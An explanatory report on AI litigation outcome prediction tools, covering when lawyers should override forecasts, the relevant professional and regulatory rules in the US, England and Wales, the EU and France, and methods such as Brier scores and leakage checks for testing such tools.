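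In the 2024 review, explanations from the AI made no significant difference, while in the 2026 review people gained more from AI that explained its answers. The evidence in both reviews more consistently favours dividing tasks between the person and the AI. Only three experiments in the 2024 review divided the work in advance, with promising but inconclusive results. The 2026 review found better performance where there was some division, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could explain it.

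### The dispute over overrides

One view is that lawyers should feel free to depart from a forecast because they see evidence that the model lacks, such as the engineer's email in the supplier's case. *Man and machine* makes a similar point about judges, who may notice features of a case that are missing from an algorithm's data.

The opposing view is that lawyers who can override a good forecast will do so too often. Each override seems justified at the time, but lawyers are optimistic about their clients' cases and apply the recorded facts less consistently than the algorithm does.

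A lawyer who often overrides a prediction tool can make the forecasts less accurate. Suppose a tool predicts wins and losses and is right in 75 of 100 cases. A lawyer overrides 20 of its predictions, but the tool is no more likely to be wrong in those cases than in the rest. The lawyer then reverses 15 correct predictions and fixes five wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 65%. Accuracy stays at 75% only if the tool is wrong in half of the cases the lawyer picks, which is twice its normal error rate. A lawyer who overrides only five predictions, and is right in four of those cases, raises accuracy to 78%.

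With probabilities, the size of the change matters as well as its direction. Take the earlier claims that depend on a telephone conversation, where the tool's 60% is the average of an 85% chance with a convincing witness and a 35% chance with a poor one. A solicitor meets the witness, finds her convincing, and raises the forecast to 85%. This would be correct if solicitors never misjudged witnesses. If *a* is the share of witnesses that this solicitor judges correctly, whether they are convincing or poor, the claimant's real chance is

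0.85*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*)

If a solicitor is right about 70% of witnesses, the chance is 70%, so raising the forecast from 60% to 70% would be exactly right. Raising it to 85% makes it 15 percentage points too high, a larger error than the 10 points from leaving it at 60%. The solicitor has useful information but makes the forecast worse by treating it as certain. Raising the forecast to 85% improves it only if the solicitor is right about more than 75% of witnesses.

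A solicitor shouldn't raise a forecast because the client has a good witness if most claimants who bring such claims have one too. The base rate already reflects the witnesses and documents that claimants had in the tool's past cases, so private information should change the forecast only if it shows that the client's evidence is better or worse than usual for that type of case.

A lawyer has the strongest reason to override the tool when they can identify a specific fact that the tool did not receive, that is unusual among the comparable cases, and that bears directly on the result. A missed limitation deadline meets all three conditions. So does an admission by the supplier's engineer, although the customer would still have to show how much of the delivery was faulty. A new statute can also justify an override, because the past cases were decided under the old law. If nobody has tested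 the tool on similar cases, the lawyer has little reason to defer to it.

Critics of overrides have a stronger argument when a tool has performed well on many similar cases and the lawyer has only a general feeling that this case is better. They also have a sound objection when the model already uses the information behind the lawyer's reason, such as the judge's record. Because lawyers can be too optimistic about their client's side, they have particular reason to question an upward change. But they can also lower a forecast too far, since the least confident lawyers in the study by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues succeeded much more often than they expected.

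When a lawyer's forecast differs from a tool's, both may be wrong. In *A Spectrum of Tools to Support Litigation Risk Assessment*, Heavin and Keet advise lawyers whose intuition differs greatly from a formal risk analysis to re-examine the assumptions behind both. The lawyer might find that the tool used the wrong reference class, or that her own estimate depended on a witness who has since become reluctant to testify.

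Heavin and Keet also describe decision trees, which break a case into separate questions and give each one a probability. This makes it practical to divide the questions between a tool and a lawyer. The tool could supply the rate at which courts reject a particular defence, and the lawyer could estimate how likely the judge is to believe the client's witness. The lawyer would then override the tool only on the question where the lawyer has better information. But small errors accumulate when the probabilities are multiplied. If a claimant must succeed on three independent points and has an 80% chance on each, the overall chance is 51%. If the lawyer estimates 85% for each point, the result is 61%.

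### The missing experiment

Existing experiments with lawyers and AI don't settle the dispute. For example, *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI made law students' legal work more efficient, which doesn't show whether it would improve their forecasts.

A suitable experiment would use pending cases, so that neither the lawyers nor the tool could know the results. It would compare the tool's forecasts with those of lawyers working alone and lawyers who had seen the tool's figure. The lawyers would need access to the private file, which is supposed to be their main advantage. Researchers would have to wait for the cases to end and deal with those that settled on confidential terms. They would also need to score the probabilities and record each override, since a lawyer could improve a few forecasts greatly while making many others slightly worse.

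## What do professional rules and AI laws require?

Lawyers in the United States and in England and Wales may use outcome prediction tools in advising on a case, but they are as responsible for the advice as if they had made the forecast themselves. Neither jurisdiction seems to have a binding rule specifically for these tools. Instead, general rules on competence, confidentiality, supervision and conflicts of interest apply, and regulators and professional bodies have recently issued guidance on applying them to AI. In the legal field, the European Union's AI Act mainly covers tools for courts, and a French statute makes it a crime to profile named judges.

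### Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body for lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024 to explain how its model rules of conduct apply to generative AI. National Law Review's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools* (2024) lists the duties covered: competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, raising only claims with merit, candour to the court, supervision and fees. The opinion is advisory, and JD Supra's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes that state bars and courts may take a different approach.

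The ABA's opinion on generative AI doesn't directly cover a statistical product such as Pre/Dicta. But the ABA noted that other AI tools raise similar concerns, and the rules it interpreted apply to all of a lawyer's work. There seems to be little reason to give a client less protection when a 70% forecast comes from a statistical model than when it comes from a chatbot.

To be competent, a lawyer must reasonably understand what the particular tool can and can't do, but doesn't have to be an expert in the technology. The lawyer also may not let the software advise a client or negotiate a claim on its own. A firm that forwards a tool's report to the client with only a covering note would break this rule, even if the forecast was excellent.

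How much the lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who uses software to summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer has already checked its summaries against a smaller batch and found them accurate. Forecasts are harder to check. A lawyer can compare a summary with the contract right away, but has nothing to compare with a 70% chance of winning until the case ends, and even then a single result shows little about the forecast's accuracy. The lawyer therefore has to rely on the tool's record in other cases and on a check of the facts that went into the forecast. Because a settlement is usually final, a forecast that supports one also needs more checking than a list of possible questions for a witness.

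The confidentiality rules depend on what happens to information after the lawyer enters it. Some generative tools learn from what users type and may later reveal it to someone else. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering case information into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. The lawyer has to explain why the tool would help, what information it would receive and how others could use that information against the client.

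Partners and other managers must set a clear policy on AI, train people to follow it, and make reasonable efforts to see that they do. If an associate asks a chatbot for the chance of winning and types "65%" into a memorandum without giving its source, the partner who signs the advice may take the figure for the associate's own judgment. A policy requiring a source for every percentage would prevent this.

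Lawyers must also consult the client when a tool's output will influence a significant decision. The ABA's example is relying on the tool to evaluate potential litigation outcomes. Advising a client to refuse a $240,000 offer because a chatbot gave a 70% chance of winning clearly requires consultation. The duty is less clear if the lawyer had already reached the same view and ran the tool only to compare, but telling the client is still safer because of the risk of anchoring.

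A lawyer can take a case with a poor forecast without breaching the duty to raise only meritorious claims. A claim with a 10% chance of success can still have a proper basis in law and fact, and the model rules allow a good-faith argument for changing the law. A prediction tool would probably have scored Emily B.'s claim for child support in California very low, but the claim was not frivolous.

A lawyer who charges by the hour can bill only for time spent. If running the tool takes ten minutes and checking the result takes an hour, the client pays for an hour and ten minutes, however long the same work used to take.

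### State guidance

Some states are stricter than the ABA about confidential information. As JD Supra notes, the Florida Bar's Opinion 24-1 recommends that lawyers get the client's informed consent before using any third-party generative AI program in a way that would disclose confidential information. The opinion doesn't limit that recommendation to programs that learn from users. California's state bar tells lawyers to anonymise client information and to keep confidential material out of tools that lack adequate protection.

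More recent state opinions mostly apply the same duties as the ABA. Oregon's Formal Opinion 2025-205 and the Texas ethics committee's Opinion 705, both from February 2025, cover competence, confidentiality and fees in broadly similar terms. Virginia's Legal Ethics Opinion 1901 is more generous to lawyers on fees and does not treat a fixed fee as unreasonable merely because AI shortened the work. No state opinion from 2025 or 2026 seems to impose a stricter duty than the ABA's on lawyers who rely on a litigation forecast.

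### The Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Law Society

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) sets standards for solicitors and lets them decide how to meet those standards. *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice the SRA published in August, lists the parts of its code that matter most when solicitors use AI. Solicitors must provide a competent service, supervise work effectively, keep clients' affairs confidential and not mislead clients or the court. They must also be able to justify their decisions, so they have good reason to record every override.

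The two concerns in the SRA's notice are false material that AI has put into court documents, such as citations of cases that don't exist, and confidential information that lawyers have entered into AI tools. The notice doesn't discuss litigation forecasts, but its general statements are broad enough to cover them. Solicitors remain accountable for all their advice "whether or not AI has been used in its preparation", and those who ignore the notice risk disciplinary action.

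The SRA defines AI as technology that can produce outputs nobody explicitly programmed. This definition covers a chatbot and almost certainly a model trained on past cases. A count of how often a judge has granted a motion probably falls outside it, but a solicitor would still have to use that count competently.

Courts have already criticised lawyers who did not check AI output. Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence* describes *Cork v Smith* (2026), in which the High Court publicly admonished a firm, a senior associate and a partner over two AI-generated letters to the court that contained false and misleading information. The firm gave evidence that a junior solicitor had used a tool it was piloting. The lack of similar cases about forecasts doesn't show that lawyers are using them well, because a judge can see that a letter misstates the law or the facts, but people outside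 the firm may never see a poor forecast.

In its 2023 report on AI, the Solicitors Regulation Authority expected prediction tools to help firms show clients the likely result of a claim and identify cases that should settle early. It also advised firms to tell clients when they will use AI on a case and how it will work. The report mentions a provider that claims 90% accuracy in predicting case outcomes but doesn't assess the figure, so solicitors shouldn't treat this as the regulator's approval.

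The Law Society (2021), which represents solicitors, warned in its principles on legal technology that solicitors should be cautious about misleading clients into expecting a better result, for example by using predictive software to encourage a client to litigate. The warning comes under solicitors' binding duty to act in each client's best interests, but the Law Society's paper is not mandatory guidance.

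The example concerns encouragement to sue, but a forecast can also mislead a client into settling. A solicitor who wants to close a file could use a low figure to persuade the client to accept a poor offer.

The Law Society's practical guide to buying technology, published in March 2026, covers identifying what a firm needs, choosing a supplier, negotiating the contract and evaluating the tool in use (Law Society, 2026). It treats human oversight as an ongoing requirement, so a firm can't approve a prediction tool once and then leave junior staff to use it unsupervised.

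### What the firm enters into the tool

A request for a forecast can contain some of the most sensitive information in a case. The solicitor may describe a witness who keeps changing his story or state the lowest offer the client would accept. This information would help the opponent more than most of the documents on the file.

The SRA's warning notice cites a 2026 immigration case, *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, in which the Upper Tribunal said that putting client letters into an open AI tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain. The SRA adds that doing so will probably breach confidentiality and may permanently waive legal professional privilege, the client's right to keep lawyer-client communications from the other side. The tribunal's remark was broad, and it was mainly concerned with false legal authorities, but a firm would be unwise to rely on a narrower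 reading because the client could lose both confidentiality and privilege.

Paid tools can still put client data at risk. The SRA tells firms to make sure that the data stays in a secure environment, that unauthorised third parties can't see it, and that the provider doesn't keep it longer than necessary. The provider must not train AI models on the data unless it has explicit authority and doing so is appropriate. A solicitor needs to check the contract and the tool's settings for these protections before entering anything.

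Some products avoid most of the problem because they need little information. Pre/Dicta needs only a case number or caption, whereas Predict.Law takes medical records. A solicitor using a general chatbot could reduce the risk by leaving out names and exact sums, but an unusual dispute may still be recognisable. Leaving out details that decide the case can also make the forecast worse.

### The Mazur litigation

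Besides using a prediction tool to inform advice, a firm could connect it to the case management system and use it to select which claims to issue. This raises the question of who is conducting the litigation. In England and Wales, only authorised people may conduct litigation.

In 2025 a High Court judge held that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation but couldn't conduct it themselves, even under supervision. Many firms rely on such staff, and breaking the rule is a criminal offence. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on 31 March 2026 in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), an appeal brought by CILEX, the professional body for legal executives. Coupland (2026) confirms in *Mazur* that there will be no further appeal.

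The court distinguished doing the tasks from being responsible for them. An unauthorised employee may carry out any task within the conduct of litigation on behalf of an authorised person, such as a solicitor. The solicitor is "carrying on" the litigation as long as they keep responsibility for the work and supervise it properly. Some work needs approval in advance, but for routine work, regular meetings and checks of samples may be enough.

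Legal advice is probably not part of the conduct of litigation. The Court of Appeal listed seven activities that are unlikely to fall within the legal definition, including pre-claim work, gathering evidence and giving advice in connection with court proceedings. Mondaq's *Court Of Appeal Overturns Ruling In CILEX And Others v Mazur* quotes the court's description of the seven items as "neither challenged nor debated", so the list carries less weight than a contested ruling. Still, a paralegal who runs a forecast and drafts advice on the merits is very unlikely to be committing an offence.

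The court's summary of the decision doesn't mention AI. Before the appeal, the Law Society warned that the position was unresolved where AI made key decisions that would count as conducting litigation if a person made them. Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur* reported that warning and the view of Garfield, the first regulated AI law firm, that its own technology was not conducting litigation. The Law Society has since withdrawn its earlier practice note, according to its *Mazur and the conduct of litigation*, and announced an updated version in its *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026).

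The appeal decision makes it easier to argue that a solicitor may use software for litigation tasks, because it depends on who directs and controls the work. The argument is only an analogy, since the court was considering people and, as the SRA points out, AI has no legal personality. It is also weaker if no solicitor makes the decision. Suppose a firm's system automatically issues a claim form whenever the forecast is above 60%. Issuing a claim is clearly part of the conduct of litigation. A solicitor who set the threshold and regularly reviews the cases could argue that they direct the process, but one who never looks at the cases would struggle to.

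The SRA (2026) published new supervision guidance in June to reflect the Mazur judgment. The guidance grew from nine pages to 24, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. Under a short section on AI in the SRA's *Effective supervision*, AI-assisted work should receive appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement, and an authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility for it.

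The rest of the guidance is more useful to someone supervising forecasts. Work that needs a lot of judgement usually carries more risk than routine work, so a supervisor needs to see more of it. When checking samples, supervisors should include work that the employee hasn't asked them to look at. For claims management, the SRA passes on one firm's suggestion of a standard check that claims rest on an adequate investigation of the damages available and past court awards. A valuation tool could help with that check, but the supervisor would still have to decide whether the past awards it used were comparable.

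In one of the SRA's fictional case studies, a conveyancing firm gives six paralegals a template for advice on leases. The developer changes its standard lease, but nobody updates the template and the supervising partner makes no meaningful checks, so the firm gives clients wrong advice for more than five years. A disciplinary tribunal fines the firm £15,000. A firm that kept using a prediction tool based on old case law after a statute changed would be making a similar mistake.

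### Negligent settlement advice

A client who loses money because of bad settlement advice can sue the lawyer for negligence. In England and Wales the test is whether the advice fell below the standard of a reasonably competent solicitor. American courts similarly ask whether the lawyer used the skill and care that lawyers normally use in such circumstances. Reasonable lawyers can disagree about a case's prospects, so a forecast isn't negligent just because the client lost.

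In *Moy v Pettman Smith* (2005), a barrister advised an injured man to refuse £150,000 at the door of the court, hoping that the judge would admit further medical evidence. The judge refused, and the client had to settle for less. The House of Lords held that the barrister had not been negligent and did not have to explain every consideration behind her advice. But she was advising under great pressure. A solicitor with three weeks to consider an offer and a forecast would find it harder to justify leaving out something important.

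A claim against a lawyer is more likely to succeed if the lawyer made a specific mistake, such as not reading an important document, missing a deadline or ignoring the costs consequences of a Part 36 offer. The solicitor could make similar mistakes with a prediction tool, such as treating the chance of surviving a motion to dismiss as the chance of winning at trial, or leaving the supplier's damaging email out of the facts. The tool's overall accuracy would not excuse either mistake.

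Relying on the software is unlikely to protect the solicitor as relying on a barrister sometimes does. English courts generally allow solicitors to rely on a properly instructed barrister, unless the advice is obviously wrong. A barrister reads the papers, can ask questions and owes professional duties. Few prediction tools offer similar safeguards, and a court would probably want to know why the solicitor trusted the figure in the particular case.

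A client who proves negligence must also show that better advice would have led to a better result. In the English claim for £500,000 with the £240,000 offer, suppose the solicitor negligently puts the chance of winning at 75% when a competent assessment would have been 45%. The client refuses the offer, loses at trial and ends up £132,000 out of pocket. If the client would have accepted the offer on proper advice, the loss is £372,000.

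If the client instead accepted too little, a court has to value the chance of a better result, because nobody knows who would have won. Suppose the solicitor negligently put the chance of winning at 40% when it was really 70%, and the client settled for £240,000. On the earlier figures, continuing the case was worth £290,800, so the client lost a chance worth about £50,800.

American clients face further obstacles to suing their lawyers in some states. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Muhammad v. Strassburger* (1991) that clients who agreed to a settlement generally can't sue their lawyers for negligence over it unless the lawyers committed fraud. New Jersey's Supreme Court rejected that rule the next year in *Ziegelheim v. Apollo*. Many courts also protect lawyers from liability for informed judgments on unsettled questions, which gives lawyers a reason to record how they reached their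 view.

No reported decision in either country seems to have decided whether a lawyer was negligent to rely on an AI forecast. A court could also face the opposite claim, that a lawyer was negligent not to use one. That claim would be hard to prove now, because nobody has shown that the commercial tools improve practising lawyers' predictions. The claim would become stronger if good evidence appeared and most competent firms began to use the tools.

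### Success fees

A lawyer whose fee depends on the result has a financial interest in the forecast. American lawyers often charge a contingent fee, which is a share of what the client recovers. In England and Wales, a damages-based agreement also gives the lawyer a share of the recovery. Under a conditional fee agreement, the client usually pays nothing if the claim fails and a higher fee, including a success fee, if it succeeds.

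A lawyer and client who share the proceeds can still have different interests in an offer. In the American claim for $500,000 with an offer of $240,000, suppose the lawyer gets a third of any recovery and would have to do another $80,000 worth of unpaid work to reach judgment.

| | Accepting the offer | Going on, at a 70% chance | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | $160,000 | $233,000 | 48% |
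| Lawyer | $80,000 | $37,000 | 96% |

The client does better on average by rejecting the offer if the chance of winning is above 48%, while the lawyer would rather settle unless a win is almost certain. Lawyers paid by the hour have the opposite interest. In the English version of the case, they would earn another £80,000 if the claimant refused the offer.

The same lawyer may choose the reference class, describe the facts and decide whether to override the result. Each choice lets the lawyer move a 70% forecast, perhaps unintentionally, towards a figure that favours their fee. Recording the lawyer's own estimate and the tool's first forecast makes such a shift easier to spot. If an override would benefit the lawyer financially, a colleague with no share in the fee could review it.

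Contingent and conditional fees are lawful despite this conflict, but lawyers' general duties still apply. Under the ABA's model rules, the client decides whether to settle, and the lawyer must exercise independent judgment. The SRA's code forbids solicitors to act where their own interests conflict with the client's, or where there is a significant risk of such a conflict. A regulated fee agreement alone does not normally prevent a solicitor from acting, but it does not excuse advice that puts the fee ahead of the client's interests.

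Solicitors also can't buy a client's claim before judgment as an investment, even if a tool forecasts a favourable outcome. In *Candey v Miller*, the Court of Appeal held that the ban on such transfers still applies though damages-based agreements are now lawful. Legal Futures' *Supreme Court refuses to hear two cases on solicitors’ rights* reports that the Supreme Court refused permission to appeal.

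### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU AI Act apply to systems it classes as "high-risk". Point 8 of Annex III lists as high-risk those systems intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular set of facts. It also covers systems intended for use "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which includes arbitration and mediation.

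A law firm's advisory tool appears to fall outside point 8, because the firm is neither a judicial authority nor acting on behalf of one, and the tool's forecast helps a client choose what to do rather than helping a judge decide the case. Classification under the Act depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, as shown by its instructions, sales material and technical documents. So a product sold to solicitors for merits advice doesn't become high-risk just because a judge could also find it useful.

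The words about alternative dispute resolution are less clear, but "in a similar way" refers back to helping the person or body that decides the dispute. On that reading, they would not cover a solicitor who runs a forecast before a mediation, even though the solicitor is loosely using it in alternative dispute resolution. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports this narrower reading because it refers to systems for use by dispute resolution bodies, where the outcome of the proceedings has legal effects for the parties.

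Under that reading, software that helps an arbitrator apply the law before making a binding award is high-risk. A party's private use of the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator would probably not be, because its result isn't binding. Software like the Japanese system Tamura tested is harder to classify if a dispute body uses it, because predicting whether parties will settle doesn't necessarily involve applying the law to their case.

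A firm or vendor could move a tool into the high-risk category by changing its purpose. If a vendor began marketing its merits tool to courts for deciding cases, point 8 could apply. An arbitration body that adapted a law firm's tool to help its arbitrators decide cases could take on a provider's duties.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to recognise automation bias and disregard or reverse the output. These standards are also sensible for a law firm's tool, even where the Act does not require them.

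The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act can also apply to English and American businesses, because it covers some foreign providers and users when a system's output is used in the EU.

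### France's ban on profiling judges

France restricts the profiling of judges and court clerks far more severely. Article 33 of its March 2019 justice reform law forbids anyone to reuse their identity data with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine for an individual, and a company can be fined up to five times as much.

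The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld the ban. It accepted that profiling could lead to pressure on judges or to parties choosing courts strategically, in ways that would harm the justice system. But judges exercise public power, and differences between them may reveal unfair treatment. The ban makes these differences harder to study for researchers and journalists, as well as for companies that want to sell predictions.

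A tool can still analyse published French decisions to predict the result of a type of claim, estimate damages or compare courts, as long as it doesn't use the identities of judges or clerks to profile them. A vendor would break the law if it used the identity data in French decisions to build judge filters like Lex Machina's or forecasts from judges' biographies like Pre/Dicta's. The ban has no exception for private use by law firms, so a firm that compiled its own table of named judges' decisions would also be at risk. There seems to be no reported conviction under the ban.

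The effect on accuracy may be fairly small, since information about the judge added little to the American model built by Lera and colleagues. French lawyers lose more when the result depends on which judge hears the case, because a forecast based on the whole court hides the differences between judges.

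## How should a firm test a tool before and during use?

A firm should test an outcome prediction tool on the firm's own closed cases, using only what its lawyers knew when they gave their advice. Once the tool is in use, the firm should keep comparing forecasts with results. A supplier's accuracy figure can't replace this test, but asking a few questions about the figure may show that the tool isn't worth testing.

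### Reading a claim of 90% accuracy

In its 2023 report on AI, the Solicitors Regulation Authority wrote that one provider "claims to have a 90% accuracy in predicting case outcomes". The report doesn't name the provider or explain what the tool predicts, which courts it covers, or how it was tested. A firm that hears such a claim has to get those details from the supplier.

A firm should ask which outcome a supplier's accuracy figure describes and whether the figure covers every case. The model built by Lera and colleagues was right 61% of the time, but a supplier with the same model could advertise "95% accuracy" by counting only the most confident forecasts of a win or a loss, which make up about one in twenty.

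The base rate matters just as much. If claimants win 88% of debt claims, always predicting a claimant win would be wrong in 12 cases out of 100, while a tool with 90% accuracy would be wrong in 10. If claimants won only half of the claims, 90% accuracy would reduce the errors from 50 to 10.

An English firm also needs results from the English courts it uses, because accuracy can vary between courts. Even within the United States, Lera and colleagues found cases in state courts easier to predict than those in federal courts. An accuracy figure is also less certain when it comes from fewer cases. If the 90% means 45 correct forecasts out of 50, sampling error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%.

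The supplier should train the tool on older cases and test it on later ones, using documents that existed before the decision. Documents written afterwards can reveal the result. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) predicted the results of UK Employment Tribunal claims from short summaries that a language model had drawn from the published judgments. They instructed the model to leave out the result, but human reviewers still found wording that revealed it in 26% of the 1,128 test claims.

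The best model scored 0.62 on macro-F1, a measure that gives wins, losses and other outcomes equal weight. Legal experts who read the same summaries scored about 0.51. A model given only 200 three-word phrases suspected of revealing the result, such as "respondents failed to", also outperformed the experts, scoring 0.56.

Watson and colleagues removed those phrases and retrained the best model. Its score barely fell, so they conclude that judgments still contain useful information for forecasting. But other giveaways may have stayed in, because a language model had chosen the phrases, and a law professor who checked a sample of 30 agreed with its classification only 53% of the time. A supplier that tested its tool on claim forms and defences has much better evidence than one that tested it on judgments.

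### What to ask the supplier for

Before a trial, the firm should ask for the following documents.

- A definition of the predicted outcome, including how the supplier classified settlements, partial wins and dismissals.
- The test report, with the courts, dates, number of cases, base rate, results for each case type and any cases left out.
- A calibration table, which shows how many cases received each range of forecasts and how many of them the claimant won.
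- The date on which the training data ends and, if the product uses a language model, that model's name and training cutoff.
- The version history, and a promise to give notice before the model changes.
- The contract terms on confidentiality, training on client data, audit rights, liability for inaccurate output, and the return and deletion of data.

A firm can fairly treat a supplier's refusal to provide a table of past forecasts and results as a reason not to buy. The supplier may have good commercial reasons for not revealing how its model works, but those reasons don't apply to such a table.

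The Law Society of Ireland's *Evaluating AI Vendors*, which a consultancy developed with the society, covers the contract terms in detail. It scores a vendor on 34 criteria and gives a green light to one that gets at least 80% of the marks. None of the criteria covers how often the product's output is right, so a prediction tool could pass without any evidence that it predicts well. A vendor could also get the lowest marks on every criterion about training data and model changes and still reach 91%. The guide's separate list of "red flags" guards against this better than the total score does.

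The SRA's *Compliance tips for solicitors regarding the use of AI and technology* recommends having the supplier demonstrate that the product meets its specification, and speaking to someone who already uses it. An existing customer can say whether the tool is convenient, but probably doesn't know whether it is accurate unless they have kept a record of results.

### A trial on closed cases

A firm that wants to use a tool for disputes over unpaid invoices, for example, should test it on every such case the firm opened in a chosen period, not just the ones partners remember. The period must be long enough ago that nearly all the cases have ended, because recently opened cases that have already closed leave out the slow ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a similar warning about forecasting tests in general and recommends using only questions whose answers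 a tester could confirm whichever way they turned out.

For each case, one person then copies only the documents that the firm held on the date of the merits advice and stores the result separately. A colleague who doesn't know how the case ended writes the account and runs the tool. A case summary updated after judgment or a folder named "enforcement" can reveal the result.

When a firm tests a court statistics tool on a past case, it needs to set the date filter to the day of the advice, or the tool's count may include that case. For a model trained on past cases, the supplier would have to provide a version whose training data ended before that day.

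Before testing a tool, the firm should write down what counts as a win, how it will treat settlements and how it will read the tool's answers. The way answers are read can distort a score. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) took each model's answer from the first line of its output, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost marks because it often spread its answer over several lines. A chatbot's percentages may also vary between runs. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) averages five predictions for each question to reduce the effect of outliers, and a firm can do the same if its lawyers will also run the tool five times in practice.

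Settled cases have no winner, so a firm can't use them to test a tool that forecasts who would win at trial. The firm should report how many settled cases it left out of the test. If 70 of 100 cases settled, the test shows only how the tool performs on the other 30, and those are a poor guide to the 70 because cases that settle tend to differ from cases that don't. The firm can include settled cases when it tests a tool that estimates what a case is worth, because it knows the settlement amounts.

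For each case, the firm compares the tool's forecast with the base rate and with the advice its lawyers gave. It should calculate the base rate from earlier cases, because nobody could have known the win rate in the cases used in the test when the lawyers advised on them. Many files will contain a phrase such as "reasonable prospects" instead of a number. A lawyer who doesn't know the result could turn the phrase into a percentage, but the comparison would then partly measure that lawyer's guess.

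Closed files need the same protection as live ones, because the code of conduct quoted in the SRA's warning notice requires solicitors to keep the affairs of current and former clients confidential.

### Results that a language model already knows

A language model's training data may include the judgment in a case it is asked to forecast, or an article about that judgment. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested models on American case law by asking them to choose a cited case's holding, the legal point it decided, from five options. Given only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

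Changing the names in a file is an easy way to check whether the model's answers depend on recognising the case. It doesn't rule out that the model has seen the case before, and unusual facts could still identify the case.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that instructing a model to ignore events after a given date fails because models can't reliably separate information from before and after that date. Date-limited web searches also leak later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a search result explaining how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the question only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

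The firm should turn off web search and test the tool on cases that ended after the model's training cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out that those results can't be in the model's training data if nobody has updated it since. They also show that a common check for memorised answers, comparing scores from before and after the cutoff, doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions resolved after each model's cutoff, and four still did better on the older questions. Testers usually take this pattern as a sign of memorisation, but it appeared here because a model has more information about the world close to its cutoff.

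Published training cutoffs are approximate, so leaving a gap of several months between the cutoff and the test questions is sensible. The dates are easy to get wrong. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) left a six-month gap and treated questions resolved from 30 June 2025 as unseen. But it lists later cutoffs for three of the four Claude models it tested, as late as January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so those models could have learned some of the answers in training.

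For a new model, this rule may leave a firm with only a handful of test cases. The firm can also use its confidential settlements and unreported cases, since their results are probably not online. The safest method is to run the tool on live cases, store the forecasts where the lawyers can't see them, and compare them with the results when the cases end. That could take two years, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

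### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the results, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. For N cases,

Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (forecast − result)²

Take four forecasts of a claimant win.

| Forecast | Result | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Win (1) | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | Loss (0) | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | Win (1) | −0.4 | 0.16 |
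| 0.3 | Loss (0) | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.75, so the Brier score is 0.75 ÷ 4 = 0.1875. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Forecasting 0.5 every time scores 0.25, so these forecasts did better. The 70% forecast that lost accounts for about two-thirds of the total, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

A Brier score below 0.25 isn't necessarily good. If claimants win 80% of a certain type of case, a lawyer who predicts 80% every time will score 0.16 without assessing any individual case. Li and colleagues tested models on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. On the later questions, giving the base rate every time scored about 0.216, and the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, an improvement of only 0.024 to 0.033. The models received just the question, with no documents or web search, so a model with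 a full case file might do better.

The score can also be split into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual win rates, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate stronger cases from weaker ones. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, and is 0.25 when claimants win half the cases. In the first section's example, Tool A forecast 95% and 5% for groups in which claimants won 80% and 20% of cases, while Tool B's forecasts matched those rates. Tool A scores 0.0225 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.1825, and Tool B scores 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. The 0.0225 difference comes entirely from Tool A's overconfidence. Because uncertainty varies with the cases, a firm can fairly compare two suppliers' Brier scores only if both tools forecast the same cases.

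Squaring the error also means that even a faint memory of the result can greatly improve a language model's score. Suppose the claimant won a case, and the model would have forecast a 60% chance of that without any memory of the result, for a squared error of 0.16. If something it read in training moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the squared error falls to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie show that moving halfway to the truth removes three-quarters of the squared error.

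### How many cases are enough

A small test can reveal a very bad tool but can't confirm that a tool is good. Suppose the tool gave the claimant a 70% chance of winning in each of 50 cases, and claimants won 28. The expected number of wins is 35. The count typically varies by chance by about one standard error, which here is √(50 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 3.2 wins. The result is 7 wins below the expected number, or about 2.2 standard errors. If the forecasts were sound, the firm would see 28 wins or fewer in only about one in 40 such tests.

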